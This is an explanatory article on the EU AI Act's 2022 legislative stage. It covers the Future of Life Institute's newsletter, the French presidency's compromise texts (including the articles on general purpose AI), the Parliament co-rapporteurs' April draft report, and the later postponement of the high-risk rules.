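# The EU AI Act Newsletter, January to June 2022: the French presidency's compromise texts and the Parliament's draft report

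## The newsletter and the law it followed

*The EU AI Act Newsletter* covers the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Risto Uuk writes it, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, publishes it about every two weeks. The newsletter started in early 2022, when the Council and the European Parliament, which both had to pass the AI Act, were still working out what they wanted to change in the proposal. From January to June, France chaired the Council, where the governments of the member states meet, and rewrote the proposal part by part. In the Parliament, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two members in charge of the file, published a draft report in April, and members then tabled more than 3,300 amendments.

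FLI had a stake in the Act, and Uuk argued publicly for changes to it while also reporting on its progress. FLI had begun its EU work only in 2021, with two people: Uuk, a policy researcher, and Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat who led its dealings with the EU institutions. In January 2022 they said their priorities in Europe were to reduce the risk from increasingly powerful AI, which they thought might be existential, and to get rules on autonomous weapons. Uuk had a master's degree in philosophy and public policy from the London School of Economics and had researched trustworthy AI for the European Commission, which wrote the proposal.

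### What an issue contains

The newsletter's format shows little of that advocacy, judging by the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #19* (2022), which covers 29 November to 12 December 2022. The first of its two parts, "Legislative Process", has two items. One sets out the position the Council had just adopted, which included a narrower definition of AI, a ban on social scoring by private as well as public bodies, and an exclusion for military and national security systems. The other describes the Commission's draft request to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for technical standards on matters such as data governance and human oversight.

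The second part, "Analyses", is longer and has six one-paragraph summaries of what other organisations had published or discussed. Access Now, a digital rights group, had circulated a joint statement in favour of banning some uses of AI in migration control and adding others to the high-risk list. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, thought the high-risk class was already too wide because it would include smartphones and watercraft whose built-in AI has no safety function. An association of small technology firms wanted an independent EU AI Office with its own staff and budget. The other three items cover a US-EU roadmap on measuring AI risks, a Mozilla event on general purpose AI, and a guide to the proposed fines.

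Uuk passed no judgement on any of them. The case for a longer high-risk list appeared a few paragraphs from the case for a shorter one. If FLI's own views shaped the newsletter, they did so through the choice of what to summarise, and one issue is not enough to judge that. The first issues probably followed the same format. It was at least stable, since "Legislative Process" was still the opening heading in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026), three and a half years after #19.

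### When it began

The date of the first issue is surprisingly hard to pin down. When Brakel and Uuk took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, on 31 January 2022, they listed their work on the AI Act: a position paper, a website, a paper on manipulation. They did not list a newsletter. Nor does one appear in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2022 Newsletter* (2022), an issue of FLI's general monthly letter, although several of its items are about Uuk's work. Then, on 18 February, Jones (2022), in *FLI February 2022 Newsletter*, invited readers to subscribe to "Risto's EU AI Act newsletter". Taken together, these notices suggest a start in the first half of February. (The January silence is weak evidence, since neither list claimed to be complete.)

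The issue numbers suggest a later start. If each issue covered exactly two weeks, counting back from #19, #1 would cover 22 March to 4 April 2022. FLI was already inviting people to subscribe more than a month before that.

The newsletter came out slightly less often than every two weeks, which explains part of the difference. A podcast directory dates the narrated version of #52, by Uuk, to 14 May 2024. That makes 33 issues in the 74 weeks after #19, or one every 15.7 days. At that rate, #1 would have come out in the first days of March. For it to have come out by 18 February, the average interval during 2022 would have to be 16.5 days, equivalent to skipping three fortnightly issues between February and December. A summer break could account for that. FLI may also have opened the subscription page before there was anything to send, or Uuk may not have numbered the earliest issues. FLI's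 notices give no reason to prefer any one of these explanations.

Depending on how often it was published, the newsletter put out between seven and nine numbered issues by the end of June 2022, with the first appearing between mid-February and early April. In every case, it started after the opening weeks of the French presidency.

The newsletter was coming out every two weeks by 3 May, when Jones (2022), in *FLI April 2022 Newsletter*, recommended it to readers who would need a new source on the AI Act now that Melissa Heikkilä was no longer writing *AI: Decoded*, POLITICO's newsletter on AI policy. FLI had read *AI: Decoded* too, and its January newsletter summarised an issue on the limits of medical AI. Heikkilä's departure cannot be why Uuk started the newsletter, since FLI was already signing up subscribers two months earlier. FLI also had an interest in promoting its own newsletter.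 Still, an advocacy group was now offering to fill in for a journalist in covering a law that the group was trying to change.

### The proposal of April 2021

The Commission adopted its proposal on 21 April 2021, and it drew interest well beyond the EU. In *The EU AI Act*, an explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, Edwards (2022) expected it to become a global standard like the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, or at least to be intended as one.

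The proposal sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for, and the duties grow with the risk of the use.

At the top are practices that the Commission wanted to ban. The 2021 text listed four: manipulating people through subliminal techniques, exploiting the weaknesses of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities, and (with exceptions) live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places. The ban on manipulation covered only techniques that work beyond a person's consciousness, and only where they lead to physical or psychological harm. Uuk objected to both limits in a newspaper column that Jones summarised in February 2022. He argued that most manipulative uses of AI are not subliminal, because people consciously perceive what the system shows them, and that some of the damage is to society as a whole, for instance to the democratic process,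 rather than to any identifiable person.

Next come high-risk AI systems, which the proposal permits on conditions. A system can land in this class in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, or such a product itself; robot-assisted surgery is an example that the European Commission's *AI Act*, its web page on the law, still gives. Or it may serve one of a list of sensitive uses, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market or into service. It has to manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and show that the system conforms before anyone buys it. The "user" in the 2022 texts is whoever deploys the system, so a bank or an employer and not the person whose application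 the system scores. (The final law calls this party the "deployer".)

Most of the bulk of the law, and most of the lobbying in issue #19, concerns this tier.

Systems in the next group down carry only a duty of transparency. According to the consultancy Grayling's *Policy brief on the state of play of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, the aim is for people to know when they are dealing with an AI application. A chatbot is the usual example. All other systems are free of new obligations. They are by far the largest group, since the Commission believes most AI systems pose little or no risk.

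For the gravest breaches, companies faced fines of up to €30 million or 6% of annual turnover.

Rules based on how an AI system is used are hard to apply to general purpose systems, which have no single intended use. FLI lobbied from the beginning for the law to cover these systems.

### From proposal to law

Only the Commission can propose an EU law of this kind, and the proposal becomes law only once the Council and the Parliament have both adopted the same text. Each first decides on its own changes, and then the two negotiate. In early 2022 both were still deciding on their changes to the AI Act, so the newsletter could only report on drafts.

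In the Council, the work starts with national officials in a working party. The Council presidency, which passes to another member state every six months, chairs the meetings and circulates compromise texts, which are non-binding redrafts with wording the governments might agree on. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), a later compromise text, includes a history of how the presidencies divided the work. Slovenia, which held the presidency in the second half of 2021, redrafted Articles 1 to 7 and Annexes I to III. France redrafted the rest, Articles 8 to 85 and Annexes IV to IX, and presented a complete version on 17 June 2022. Czechia took over next, and in December 2022 the governments settled on a general approach, the Council's agreed position for the negotiations. This is the "common position" that leads issue #19.

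Much of this happens out of public view. The working party discussed the file at about ten meetings in the first five months of 2022, according to the dates in a progress report (Council of the EU, 2022). The compromise text that includes the drafting history is marked "LIMITE", which the Council uses for papers it does not routinely release to the public. A reader outside Brussels had to rely on leaks, specialist reporters, or someone like Uuk to collect both.

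The Parliament works more openly than the Council and was slower. Two committees shared the lead, and each named a co-rapporteur. IMCO, the committee for the internal market and consumer protection, named Benifei, and LIBE, the committee for civil liberties, justice and home affairs, named Tudorache. Their draft report opened the committee debate but committed no one else to it. Other members could then table amendments, each changing one provision, and the co-rapporteurs had to build majorities from them. The whole Parliament votes after the committees do. The joint committee report reached the whole Parliament on 22 May 2023, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), an entry in its register of legislation. By then the Council had been ready with its position for over five months.

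In the last stage, the Parliament and the Council negotiated with each other, with the Commission taking part. Uuk titled issue #53 of the newsletter, on 28 May 2024, "The Law Is Finally Adopted", and the EU's Official Journal published the text on 12 July 2024. The law included a chapter on general-purpose AI models that was not in the proposal.

### The newsletter and the Act since

By then Uuk had many more readers, though the figures come from FLI and from undated biographical notes. FLI's AI Act website gives over 40,000 subscribers, Tech Policy Press' *Risto Uuk* over 45,000, and his FLI staff page, *Risto Uuk*, over 50,000. The staff page also credits him with helping to shape the Act's provisions on general-purpose AI. He is now FLI's head of European policy and research.

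Issue #100 of The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026) came out on 20 April 2026, and Uuk marked it by taking questions from subscribers. The publication has since become a "Newsletter & Podcast". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published on 24 November, used the heading "Developments" for its first part in place of "Legislative Process". The new heading fits better because the three items under it cover meetings of two of the Act's governance bodies and a draft template for the fundamental rights assessments that some deployers will have to make. Under "Analyses", Uuk summarised a news report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about safety incidents.

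The Act applies only in part. Its first eight prohibitions took effect in February 2025, and a ninth, on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material, in December 2026. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

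The high-risk rules do not apply yet. In 2026 the Council and the Parliament agreed to postpone them in an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. One reason was the delay to the technical standards, whose draft request Uuk had reported in issue #19. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026. Raposo (2026), who considers the high-risk requirements excessive, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the postponement has provided more time but left the requirements much as they were.

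## The French presidency's compromise texts

France began by rewriting the proposal's requirements for high-risk AI systems, which the EU has now postponed to 2027 and 2028. The French presidency circulated its version on 13 January 2022, two weeks into its term.

A compromise text is a non-binding draft. The presidency writes it from governments' written comments and marks each change against the Commission's proposal. A government can accept a clause and oppose it months later, and the next presidency can delete it. But the presidency controls the wording that everyone else debates. Slovenia's article on general purpose AI, for example, was the basis for debate on the subject for five and a half months, until France deleted it.

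### From January to June

The Council marked the January text LIMITE, but Statewatch (2022), a British civil liberties group that publishes restricted EU documents, put it online two weeks later. The text covered Articles 8 to 15, which set the requirements for high-risk systems, and the working party discussed it on 18 January.

Most of the changes made providers' work easier. The Commission had wanted training data to be free of errors and complete. France added "to the best extent possible", explaining in a Council of the EU note that data sets can never be completely free of errors. France made a bigger concession by limiting risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information for users. A provider could then leave any other risk out of its analysis, however serious. France also acknowledged that the requirements can conflict.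 For example, collecting less personal data protects privacy but can make a system harder to test for fairness. Small firms could submit their own equivalent of the technical documentation if the authority approved.

France's compromise text on Articles 16 to 29, which cover the duties of providers and users, followed on 3 February, and the working party discussed it a week later, according to Statewatch. France added rules to make providers and users cooperate, and clarified when another company in the supply chain takes over the provider's duties.

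The next part, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), is dated 15 February and shares its title with most of the French series. It covers Articles 40 to 52, on standards, conformity checks and transparency. Standards matter a great deal because the authorities presume that a company following them complies with the law. France listed aims that the Commission should set for the standards bodies, including safety, investment and the Union's "digital sovereignty". It also proposed letting police put a high-risk system into service in an emergency and ask for authorisation during or after its use.

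By early April France had also drafted Articles 53 to 55a, on support for innovation. The main measure is the regulatory sandbox, in which a company develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision. The draft would allow sandbox tests in real-life conditions, and also some unsupervised real-world testing.

Officials from justice and interior ministries joined a meeting on 7 April about police use of AI. The proposal's ban on live facial recognition already had exceptions for certain searches and threats and for suspects of certain serious crimes. France's paper for the meeting, which also appears in a note from the Council of the EU, extended the exceptions to further offences with a maximum sentence of at least five years. It excluded identity verification, such as a face scan to enter a building, from the definition. It also proposed that the ban should not cover identity checks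 on people who refuse to say who they are or cannot do so, and put this proposal in square brackets to show that it was sensitive. It deleted the procedure that let other governments or the Commission object to an emergency authorisation. Several of these changes plainly gave the police more freedom to use the technology, though France described many of them as clarifications.

On 25 April, France issued compromise texts for Articles 30 to 39 and 59 to 62, which cover the bodies that certify systems, the national authorities, the EU database of high-risk systems and monitoring after sale. The working party discussed them three days later. France dropped the requirement for a single national supervisory authority, which gave governments more freedom to organise enforcement.

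The fines were in Articles 70 to 85, which the working party discussed on 5 May. France kept the top band of €30 million or 6% of turnover for banned practices. The Commission had put data governance failures in the same band, but France moved them down to the next one, €20 million or 4%. It set a ceiling of 3% of turnover for small and medium-sized firms and start-ups. In *Artificial intelligence, French Presidency of EU Council specifies amount of fines applicable*, Agence Europe took this to mean that such firms could never pay more than 3%.

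The rules on fines for small firms were poorly drafted, though. In the version the Council of the EU circulated on 3 May, the clause ended with "whichever is higher". On a literal reading, the flat €30 million still applied to small firms, because none has the €1 billion turnover above which 3% would exceed that amount. In the lowest band, for giving authorities false information, the percentage for small firms (3%) was higher than the one for large companies (2%). France revised the wording on fines again in June.

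The same text extended everyone's preparation time from 24 months to 36. The final law returned to 24 months for most of its rules, but the 2026 postponement extended this to 40 months for companies whose systems are on the high-risk list.

On 15 June, France combined its partial compromise texts into one. Apart from the changes to fines, the substantive changes were mostly about innovation. France shortened the article on sandboxes and removed a legal basis for collecting personal data, which it had added earlier but now feared a court would find incompatible with the GDPR. According to Statewatch, a text that the working party accepts goes to Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors, and then to ministers. The combined text went to the working party on 17 June and then to the Czech presidency.

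### What France left open

By then ministers had received a Council of the EU progress report, which the presidency finished on 16 May for their meeting on 3 June. The report comes closest to recording agreement on two points. The vast majority of governments wanted one law for all sectors, not a separate one for the police, and they broadly welcomed the exclusion of national security. The rest of the report describes what France had changed, then lists what still needed work.

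Some governments still thought the definition of AI was too broad to separate it from ordinary software, and there were concerns that the high-risk category might include harmless systems. Some wanted enforcement to be less decentralised. On police use, some asked for stricter limits and others for looser ones. Governments also disagreed about how freely the Commission should be able to update the lists of AI techniques and high-risk uses.

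The report lists general purpose AI among the matters that France had addressed, not among the open issues, although the working party did not discuss the new articles until the following day.

### General purpose AI: two opposite answers

The Commission had not mentioned general purpose systems in its proposal, although almost every duty in it depends on a system's intended purpose. Mozilla (2022) read the proposal to mean that a company that adapted a general purpose system to a specific use would take on all the provider's responsibilities.

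In November 2021, the Slovenian presidency proposed an Article 52a, which made explicit that selling or using a general purpose system did not by itself bring the system under the Act. Anyone who put such a system to a regulated use, or built it into a product that had a regulated use, would become the provider, whether or not they modified it. The same rule applied to open-source software. In the Council of the EU's note, the presidency explained that general purpose systems had no intended purpose within the meaning of the law and should not trigger any of its requirements.

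In February, France moved the article on general purpose AI and marked it as under review. On 13 May, it replaced the article with Articles 4a to 4c, which are in another note from the Council of the EU. The new articles define a general purpose AI system as one "intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions", such as image recognition or translation. People may use such a system in many contexts and build it into many other systems. The definition also covers open-source systems.

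Article 4b applied to any general purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one. The system's developer had to meet five of the requirements for high-risk systems: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, instructions for use, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where those requirements referred to an intended purpose, the developer had to read it as "possible high-risk use". France left out the requirements for automatic logging and human oversight. The developer had to check its own compliance, sign a declaration of conformity and monitor the system after sale. It also had to give companies building high-risk products the information they needed to comply, while protecting trade secrets "as appropriate".

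Small and medium-sized developers were exempt from these duties. Under Article 4c, a developer of any size was also exempt if it excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions and did so in good faith. The exclusion did not count if the developer had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. A developer that learned of a significant trend of misuse had to act against it.

### A CV-screening tool under both texts

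Suppose a firm with 30 employees buys access to a large developer's language model and builds a tool that ranks job applications, which an employer then uses. Sorting job applications is on the high-risk list, so somebody has to meet the requirements. The table assumes that the developer has not excluded high-risk uses.

| Duty | Slovenian text | French text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manage risks | Firm | Developer for the model, firm for the tool |
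| Check the data, including for bias | Firm | Developer for the model, firm for the tool |
| Write technical documentation | Firm | Developer for the model, firm for the tool |
| Supply instructions for use | Firm | Developer for the model, firm for the tool |
| Ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Firm | Developer for the model, firm for the tool |
| Build in automatic logging | Firm | Firm |
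| Design the tool so that people can oversee it | Firm | Firm |
| Give the firm the information it needs to comply | Nobody | Developer, subject to trade secrets |
| Monitor the tool in use | Employer | Employer |

The model might rank women's applications lower because of something in its training data. The Slovenian text requires the firm to examine that data for bias, but the developer holds the data and owes the firm nothing under the Act. The firm could ask for access in its contract, but Lilian Edwards, the Newcastle law professor who wrote the Ada Lovelace Institute's explainer on the Act, thought the firm was "highly unlikely" to get it. In a passage in Open Future's *Ada Lovelace publishes expert opinion on regulating AI in Europe* (2022), Edwards argued that Article 52a cleared the large suppliers of responsibility even though only they had the data and the power to change the model.

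The French text requires the developer to check the data itself and to tell the firm what it needs to know. The firm keeps all its own duties, since it still sells a high-risk product under its own name. The exemption for small companies does not help the firm, because it covers only the duties of developers of general purpose AI.

If the developer's instructions rule out high-risk uses, the firm is in the same position as under the Slovenian text, except that it is also breaching those instructions. If the developer is itself a small company, the firm is in that same position but breaches nothing by using the model. The French text therefore helps the firm only when the developer is large and wants customers in high-risk fields.

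### The argument over the French text

FLI, the newsletter's publisher, was a party to this dispute, and so was Uuk. He was the contact for FLI's position paper, presented on the subject to parliamentary assistants in May, and co-wrote an article about it.

FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told a Parliament hearing on 21 March, while the Slovenian exemption still stood, that general purpose systems should meet at least Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Otherwise, he argued, liability would shift from the American or Chinese companies that own the systems to the European ones that build on them. Other speakers largely agreed, according to *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022). Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said it made sense to test a system once, at its source, rather than at each of the many smaller companies that integrate it. Catelijne Muller of ALLAI,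 an organisation for responsible AI, compared developers of general purpose systems to chemical makers, who are liable for a substance even when they do not know what buyers will do with it.

The position paper, Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), turned this into draft articles. A single flaw in a general purpose system could affect hundreds of products, it argued, and researchers had already found anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, the OpenAI language model. FLI finished the paper before France showed its hand, and the two drafts differ in ways that matter:

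- FLI defined a general purpose system by what it is *able* to do, while France went by what the provider *intends*. A developer can more easily dispute its intentions than its system's abilities.
- FLI wanted an outside body to assess each system. France let developers assess themselves.
- FLI had neither an exemption for small developers nor a way out through the instructions for use.

FLI still greeted the French text as a victory, with the headline "France backs major FLI position" in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022). It is unclear how much FLI influenced the text, since ALLAI and Edwards had made similar arguments and several governments had submitted comments on Article 52a.

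At the end of May, Kris Shrishak, a technology fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, and Uuk complained in *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (2022) that the Act placed all responsibility for the safety of these systems on their users. This was a fair description of the Slovenian text but not of the French one, which was by then two weeks old. Their remedy, quoted in Open Future's *Future of Life Institute's op-ed on GPAI* (2022), was to treat developers as providers and the companies applying their systems as "exactly that: users". That seems to go too far. The developer of the language model does not know which criteria the CV-screening firm has chosen or which applicants it tested the tool on, so somebody has to answer for the tool as well as the model. FLI's position paper had allowed for this by letting several companies be providers at once.

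In *Inside Europe's fight for ethical AI*, Williams reports that Edwards called the French text "a big improvement" but saw two problems. The protection for trade secrets could "pretty much render this duty non-existent", because a developer could withhold exactly what a downstream company needs. The developer's list of duties also left out human oversight. Edwards conceded that this duty would be extremely tough for a general purpose developer to meet, but said downstream companies could not do much about it on their own. Benifei also wanted the full set of requirements to apply.

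Not everyone who worried about powerful AI wanted the law to cover general purpose systems. In *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant leaned towards the Slovenian exemption, arguing that rules written for narrow high-risk products would be wrong for general systems. This participant thought no regulation was better than inappropriate regulation because it left room for something better later. Another suggested a lighter conformity assessment for the developers of general systems, which is close to what France proposed.

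Industry groups objected that the French text was too broad. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the trade association DigitalEurope, told Williams that most companies using general purpose AI would not use it for anything high-risk, and asked whether they should all have to meet these requirements. In September BSA (2022), a software trade association, led ten industry groups in urging the EU to leave general purpose AI out of the Act entirely. They argued that if it were included, the Act would no longer match duties to risk, and makers of low-risk AI would face retroactive duties that were "virtually impossible" to meet. They also expected this to harm open-source work and slow the adoption of AI in Europe.

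Almost any capable language model "may be used" to screen CVs, so Article 4b would have covered nearly all of them, including those that nobody ever used that way. France's answer was the exclusion in Article 4c, but developers could not rely on it. The exclusion would not count if a developer had reason to expect misuse, and developers of more popular models would have more reason to expect it.

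The claim that compliance was impossible is weaker, because France asked developers to consider possible high-risk uses, and the high-risk list is finite. On cost, FLI argued that one assessment by the developer would spare hundreds of smaller companies much of the work. The associations were partly right about open source, since the exemption would have covered small developers but not a large company that gives its model away.

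### What became of Articles 4a to 4c

The Czech presidency kept the French structure for general purpose AI in its own drafts, and its October definition was still almost word for word the French one. After two more meetings of the working party, the ambassadors agreed on the final version on 18 November, according to the Council of the EU, and ministers adopted the general approach on 6 December. Under this text, general purpose systems that might be used for high-risk purposes would have to meet high-risk requirements, but only once the Commission had specified in a later act how these should apply.

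By contrast, the final law's chapter on general purpose AI covers models, not systems, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024) points out. A general purpose *system* falls under the ordinary rules for its level of risk. Lawmakers added the separate regime for models after ChatGPT appeared, and used the amount of training computation to identify which models it covers and which have "systemic risk". CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, doubts that computation is a good measure of risk, and describes the result as a chain of model providers, system providers and deployers. The CV-screening firm is in the middle of that chain and is responsible for its tool as the provider of a high-risk system. The developer of the language model has separate duties, whether or not anyone uses the model to screen CVs.

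## The joint committee lead and the April draft report

The Parliament's committees spent seven months arguing over who should handle the proposal. On the evening of 1 December 2021, a month before the French presidency began, the leaders of the political groups split the lead between IMCO and LIBE, according to Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021). The Parliament had not yet held a joint meeting on the proposal when France circulated its first compromise text in January 2022.

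### Why two committees shared the lead

The committee in charge of a proposal writes the Parliament's first draft and later negotiates with the Council, so committees have reason to compete for the lead. Several had a claim to the AI Act. Most of it is in IMCO's area because it is product law, under which providers check their systems, affix a CE marking and sell them across the internal market. But the proposal also restricts facial recognition by the police and regulates AI in asylum and criminal justice, which are in LIBE's area. The Commission had used two treaty articles as its legal basis, one on the internal market and another, for the facial recognition rules, on personal data.

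Three more committees, JURI (legal affairs), ITRE (industry and research) and CULT (culture and education), had narrower claims. The high-risk list included courts, which relate to JURI's work, and exams, which relate to CULT's.

The group leaders chose the joint committee procedure under Rule 58 of the Parliament's rules. In this procedure, the two committees meet and vote together on a single draft by two rapporteurs, one from each committee. The chairs of both committees presided together over the first joint meeting, according to its Swedish-language minutes, the European Parliament's *Protokoll från sammanträdet den 25 januari 2022* (2022).

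JURI, ITRE and CULT became associated committees under Rule 57. The lead committees may normally ignore another committee's opinion, but they must accept an associated committee's amendments without a vote where the subject is that committee's exclusive responsibility. JURI's rapporteur, Axel Voss, wrote a draft opinion before the lead committees produced their draft report, and the numbering of JURI's amendments to the proposal had reached 527 by 24 March, as the European Parliament's *Amendments 310* (2022) shows. ITRE's opinion, by Eva Maydell, followed on 14 June, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Nicola BEER related to 2021/0106(COD)*.

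A European Parliament briefing lists Benifei, an Italian social democrat, as rapporteur when IMCO was still the provisional lead, before it shared the lead with LIBE. Tudorache, a Romanian member of the liberal Renew group, could become co-rapporteur only once LIBE shared the lead, so he must have been appointed between 1 December and the first joint meeting on 25 January. A European Parliament press release announced that meeting and included statements from both men.

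### A draft by two members

The co-rapporteurs finished their text on 11 April, according to IAPP's *MEPs finalized draft artificial intelligence proposal*. Fair Trials, a criminal justice organisation, had seen a leaked copy by then. The official version is dated 20 April and became public the next day, exactly a year after the Commission's proposal. Benifei and Tudorache (2022) proposed 309 amendments over 161 pages in *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation*.

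These were proposals from two members, and nobody had voted on them. Some people still took them for the Parliament's position, as CR-online's *European Parliament adopts its position on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) does in its title. The mistake is easy to make because a draft report opens with the resolution that the Parliament would pass at the end of the process, including the words "Adopts its position at first reading". The report number in that resolution, A9-0000/2021, is a placeholder, which shows that the text had not been adopted. The ICCL (2022), the Irish civil liberties group where Kris Shrishak worked, was closer but still wrong when it called the draft the two committees' negotiating position.

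The timetable set a vote for November 2022. The committees voted in May 2023, by 84 to 7 with 12 abstentions, and the whole Parliament took its position on 14 June 2023, according to European Parliament minutes.

In their explanatory statement, the co-rapporteurs described the draft as the points on which they "could easily agree". The biggest omission was remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition. Computer Weekly's *EU lawmakers propose limited ban on predictive policing systems* reported that the two could not agree on it and left it out, so the Commission's wording stood. They also kept the Commission's fine levels, its list of AI techniques and its restriction of the social scoring ban to public authorities. They widened the definition of emotion recognition but did not ban the practice. IAPP also listed regulatory sandboxes as unresolved, but the published draft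 has six modest amendments on them.

They did not amend the ban on subliminal manipulation either, but they changed what it would cover. A new definition in Article 3 describes subliminal techniques as stimuli "below or above the threshold of conscious human perception", which is odd because "subliminal" normally means below that threshold. The change would have met Uuk's objection about consciously perceived manipulation, but not the one about harm to society.

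### The high-risk list

The co-rapporteurs added far more uses to the high-risk list in Annex III than they removed. The additions included AI that decides who is eligible for health or life insurance, sorts emergency calls, triages emergency patients, influences voters, counts ballots or significantly affects children's personal development. A revised Article 7 would let the Commission later add whole new areas to the list, whereas the Commission's own proposal had allowed only new uses within the eight existing areas.

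Benifei and Tudorache also deleted an exception for credit scoring. The Commission had exempted small providers that build a scoring system for their own use, because the effects would be limited in scale. They replied that a biased system can still affect people's lives, even if it affects only a few people.

The boldest entry, written seven months before ChatGPT's release, covers "AI authors", systems that use little human input to write complex text that would falsely appear to be a person's work. A tool for writing novels would have had to meet the same requirements as one for sorting job applicants, and Article 29(6b) would have required its users to tell readers each time that AI had produced the text. The two rules were hard to reconcile, since clearly labelled text does not falsely appear human. A provider could have argued that its system was not high-risk as long as its customers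 followed the labelling rule. Deepfakes of real people were in the same category.

### Rights, registers and enforcement

The Commission's proposal imposed duties on providers and users but offered very little to the people AI systems assess. Under the draft report, an employer using the CV-screening tool from the previous section would have to tell applicants about it (Article 29(6a)). An applicant who thought the tool had violated her fundamental rights could complain to the national authority, which would have three months to give a preliminary response and six to decide (Article 68j). If it missed those deadlines, she could go to court (Article 68k). A recital also mentions compensation, but none of the new articles provides for it.

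Public authorities would have to register their use of high-risk systems in the EU database before starting (Article 51), so that citizens could look up which systems each authority uses. The entry would include a summary of the authority's fundamental rights impact assessment, but no article in the draft requires an authority to carry one out. Article 68a also refers to an Article 67e that does not exist, and two consecutive paragraphs of Article 29 are nearly identical, so the co-rapporteurs were evidently still rearranging the text late in the drafting.

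Article 68a itself would let the Commission take over a case from national authorities. The explanatory statement describes this as a power for infringements that affect three or more member states, but the article is wider. The Commission could step in

- when it suspects a "widespread infringement", which roughly means one that affects three countries,
- when a system's risk is likely to affect at least 45 million people, or
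- when authorities in two or more countries have failed to act on a suspected infringement.

It could then inspect premises unannounced, demand source code, reverse engineer the system and impose fines. This approach followed the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

The draft opposed France's position on two points. The co-rapporteurs insisted on the single national supervisory authority that France had dropped. They also deleted the whole article on emergency exemptions, arguing that an unchecked system might make the emergency worse. France had wanted to extend those exemptions for the police. But the co-rapporteurs made the same concession as France on errors in training data.

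### Data protection and general purpose AI

Several amendments tie the Act to the GDPR. A new Article 2(5a) makes clear that data protection law applies in full. Providers and users would have 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a serious incident, matching the GDPR's deadline for data breaches.

The most consequential of these changes is the deletion of Article 10(5), which in the Commission's proposal let providers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health data, where this was strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The co-rapporteurs objected that the AI Act should not create a separate legal basis for using personal data. But in Article 10(2) they also added a duty to detect and mitigate bias. To find out whether a CV-screening tool ranks applicants from one ethnic group lower, a provider generally needs to know which applicants belong to that group. The draft would have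 required providers to do more about bias while removing the Act's permission to use such data.

General purpose AI appears only in the draft report's explanatory statement. The co-rapporteurs wrote there that the law should not exclude any type of AI system in advance, "including general purpose AI", and that providers unable to meet an obligation could share it with users by contract. Tudorache defended the broad scope again when the committees discussed the draft on 11 May, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’*.

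This does less than it seems to, because under the draft's Article 28, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If a firm turned a language model into a CV-screening tool, the firm would therefore bear all the responsibility and the model's developer none, unless the model itself counted as an "AI author". The result is nearly the same as under Slovenia's exemption. France's Articles 4a to 4c, which came out two days after the committee discussion, required much more of developers.

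### Predictive policing in two cases

The Commission's high-risk list had included software that predicts crime by profiling people, so police could use it if it met the requirements. Benifei and Tudorache moved it to the list of banned practices, as Article 5(1)(ca).

Suppose a police force buys software that scores how likely a named man is to commit another burglary, based on his record and personality. The draft bans such software, however accurate or well documented it is.

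Suppose the software instead marks the streets where burglaries are most likely next week, based on where past burglaries happened, and the force sends patrols there. The software does not assess individuals, so the ban does not apply. It does not seem to be high-risk either, because the entries on crime prediction and crime analytics concern natural persons. The force could probably use it without any new duties.

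It is less clear whether the ban covers a forecast that draws on residents' criminal records. The ban mentions the past criminal behaviour of "groups of natural persons", which could describe a neighbourhood. But it begins with "individual risk assessments", and if those words limit the rest of the clause, the ban does not cover forecasts for groups. Access Now's *EU Parliament’s Draft Of AI Act* took this narrower view, and criticised the draft for leaving out both location-based and group-based prediction.

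Critics objected that the two kinds of software can do the same harm. *Prohibit predictive and profiling AI systems in law enforcement and criminal justice* (2022), a paper from the European digital rights network EDRi, lists surveillance, fines, and stop and search among the possible consequences of a prediction. Someone who lives on a street the software flags may experience all of these without ever being scored individually. Sarah Chander of EDRi told Computer Weekly that profiling neighbourhoods can increase discriminatory policing of racialised and poor communities. The forecasts may also reinforce themselves, because extra patrols tend to record extra offences, which then raise the forecast for the same streets.

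The co-rapporteurs based their ban mainly on the presumption of innocence and the risk of discrimination. The presumption of innocence does not count against a forecast for a neighbourhood in the same way, because such a forecast does not presume that anybody is guilty. But the discrimination argument applies to places as well as people, and the co-rapporteurs did not explain why they limited the ban to individuals.

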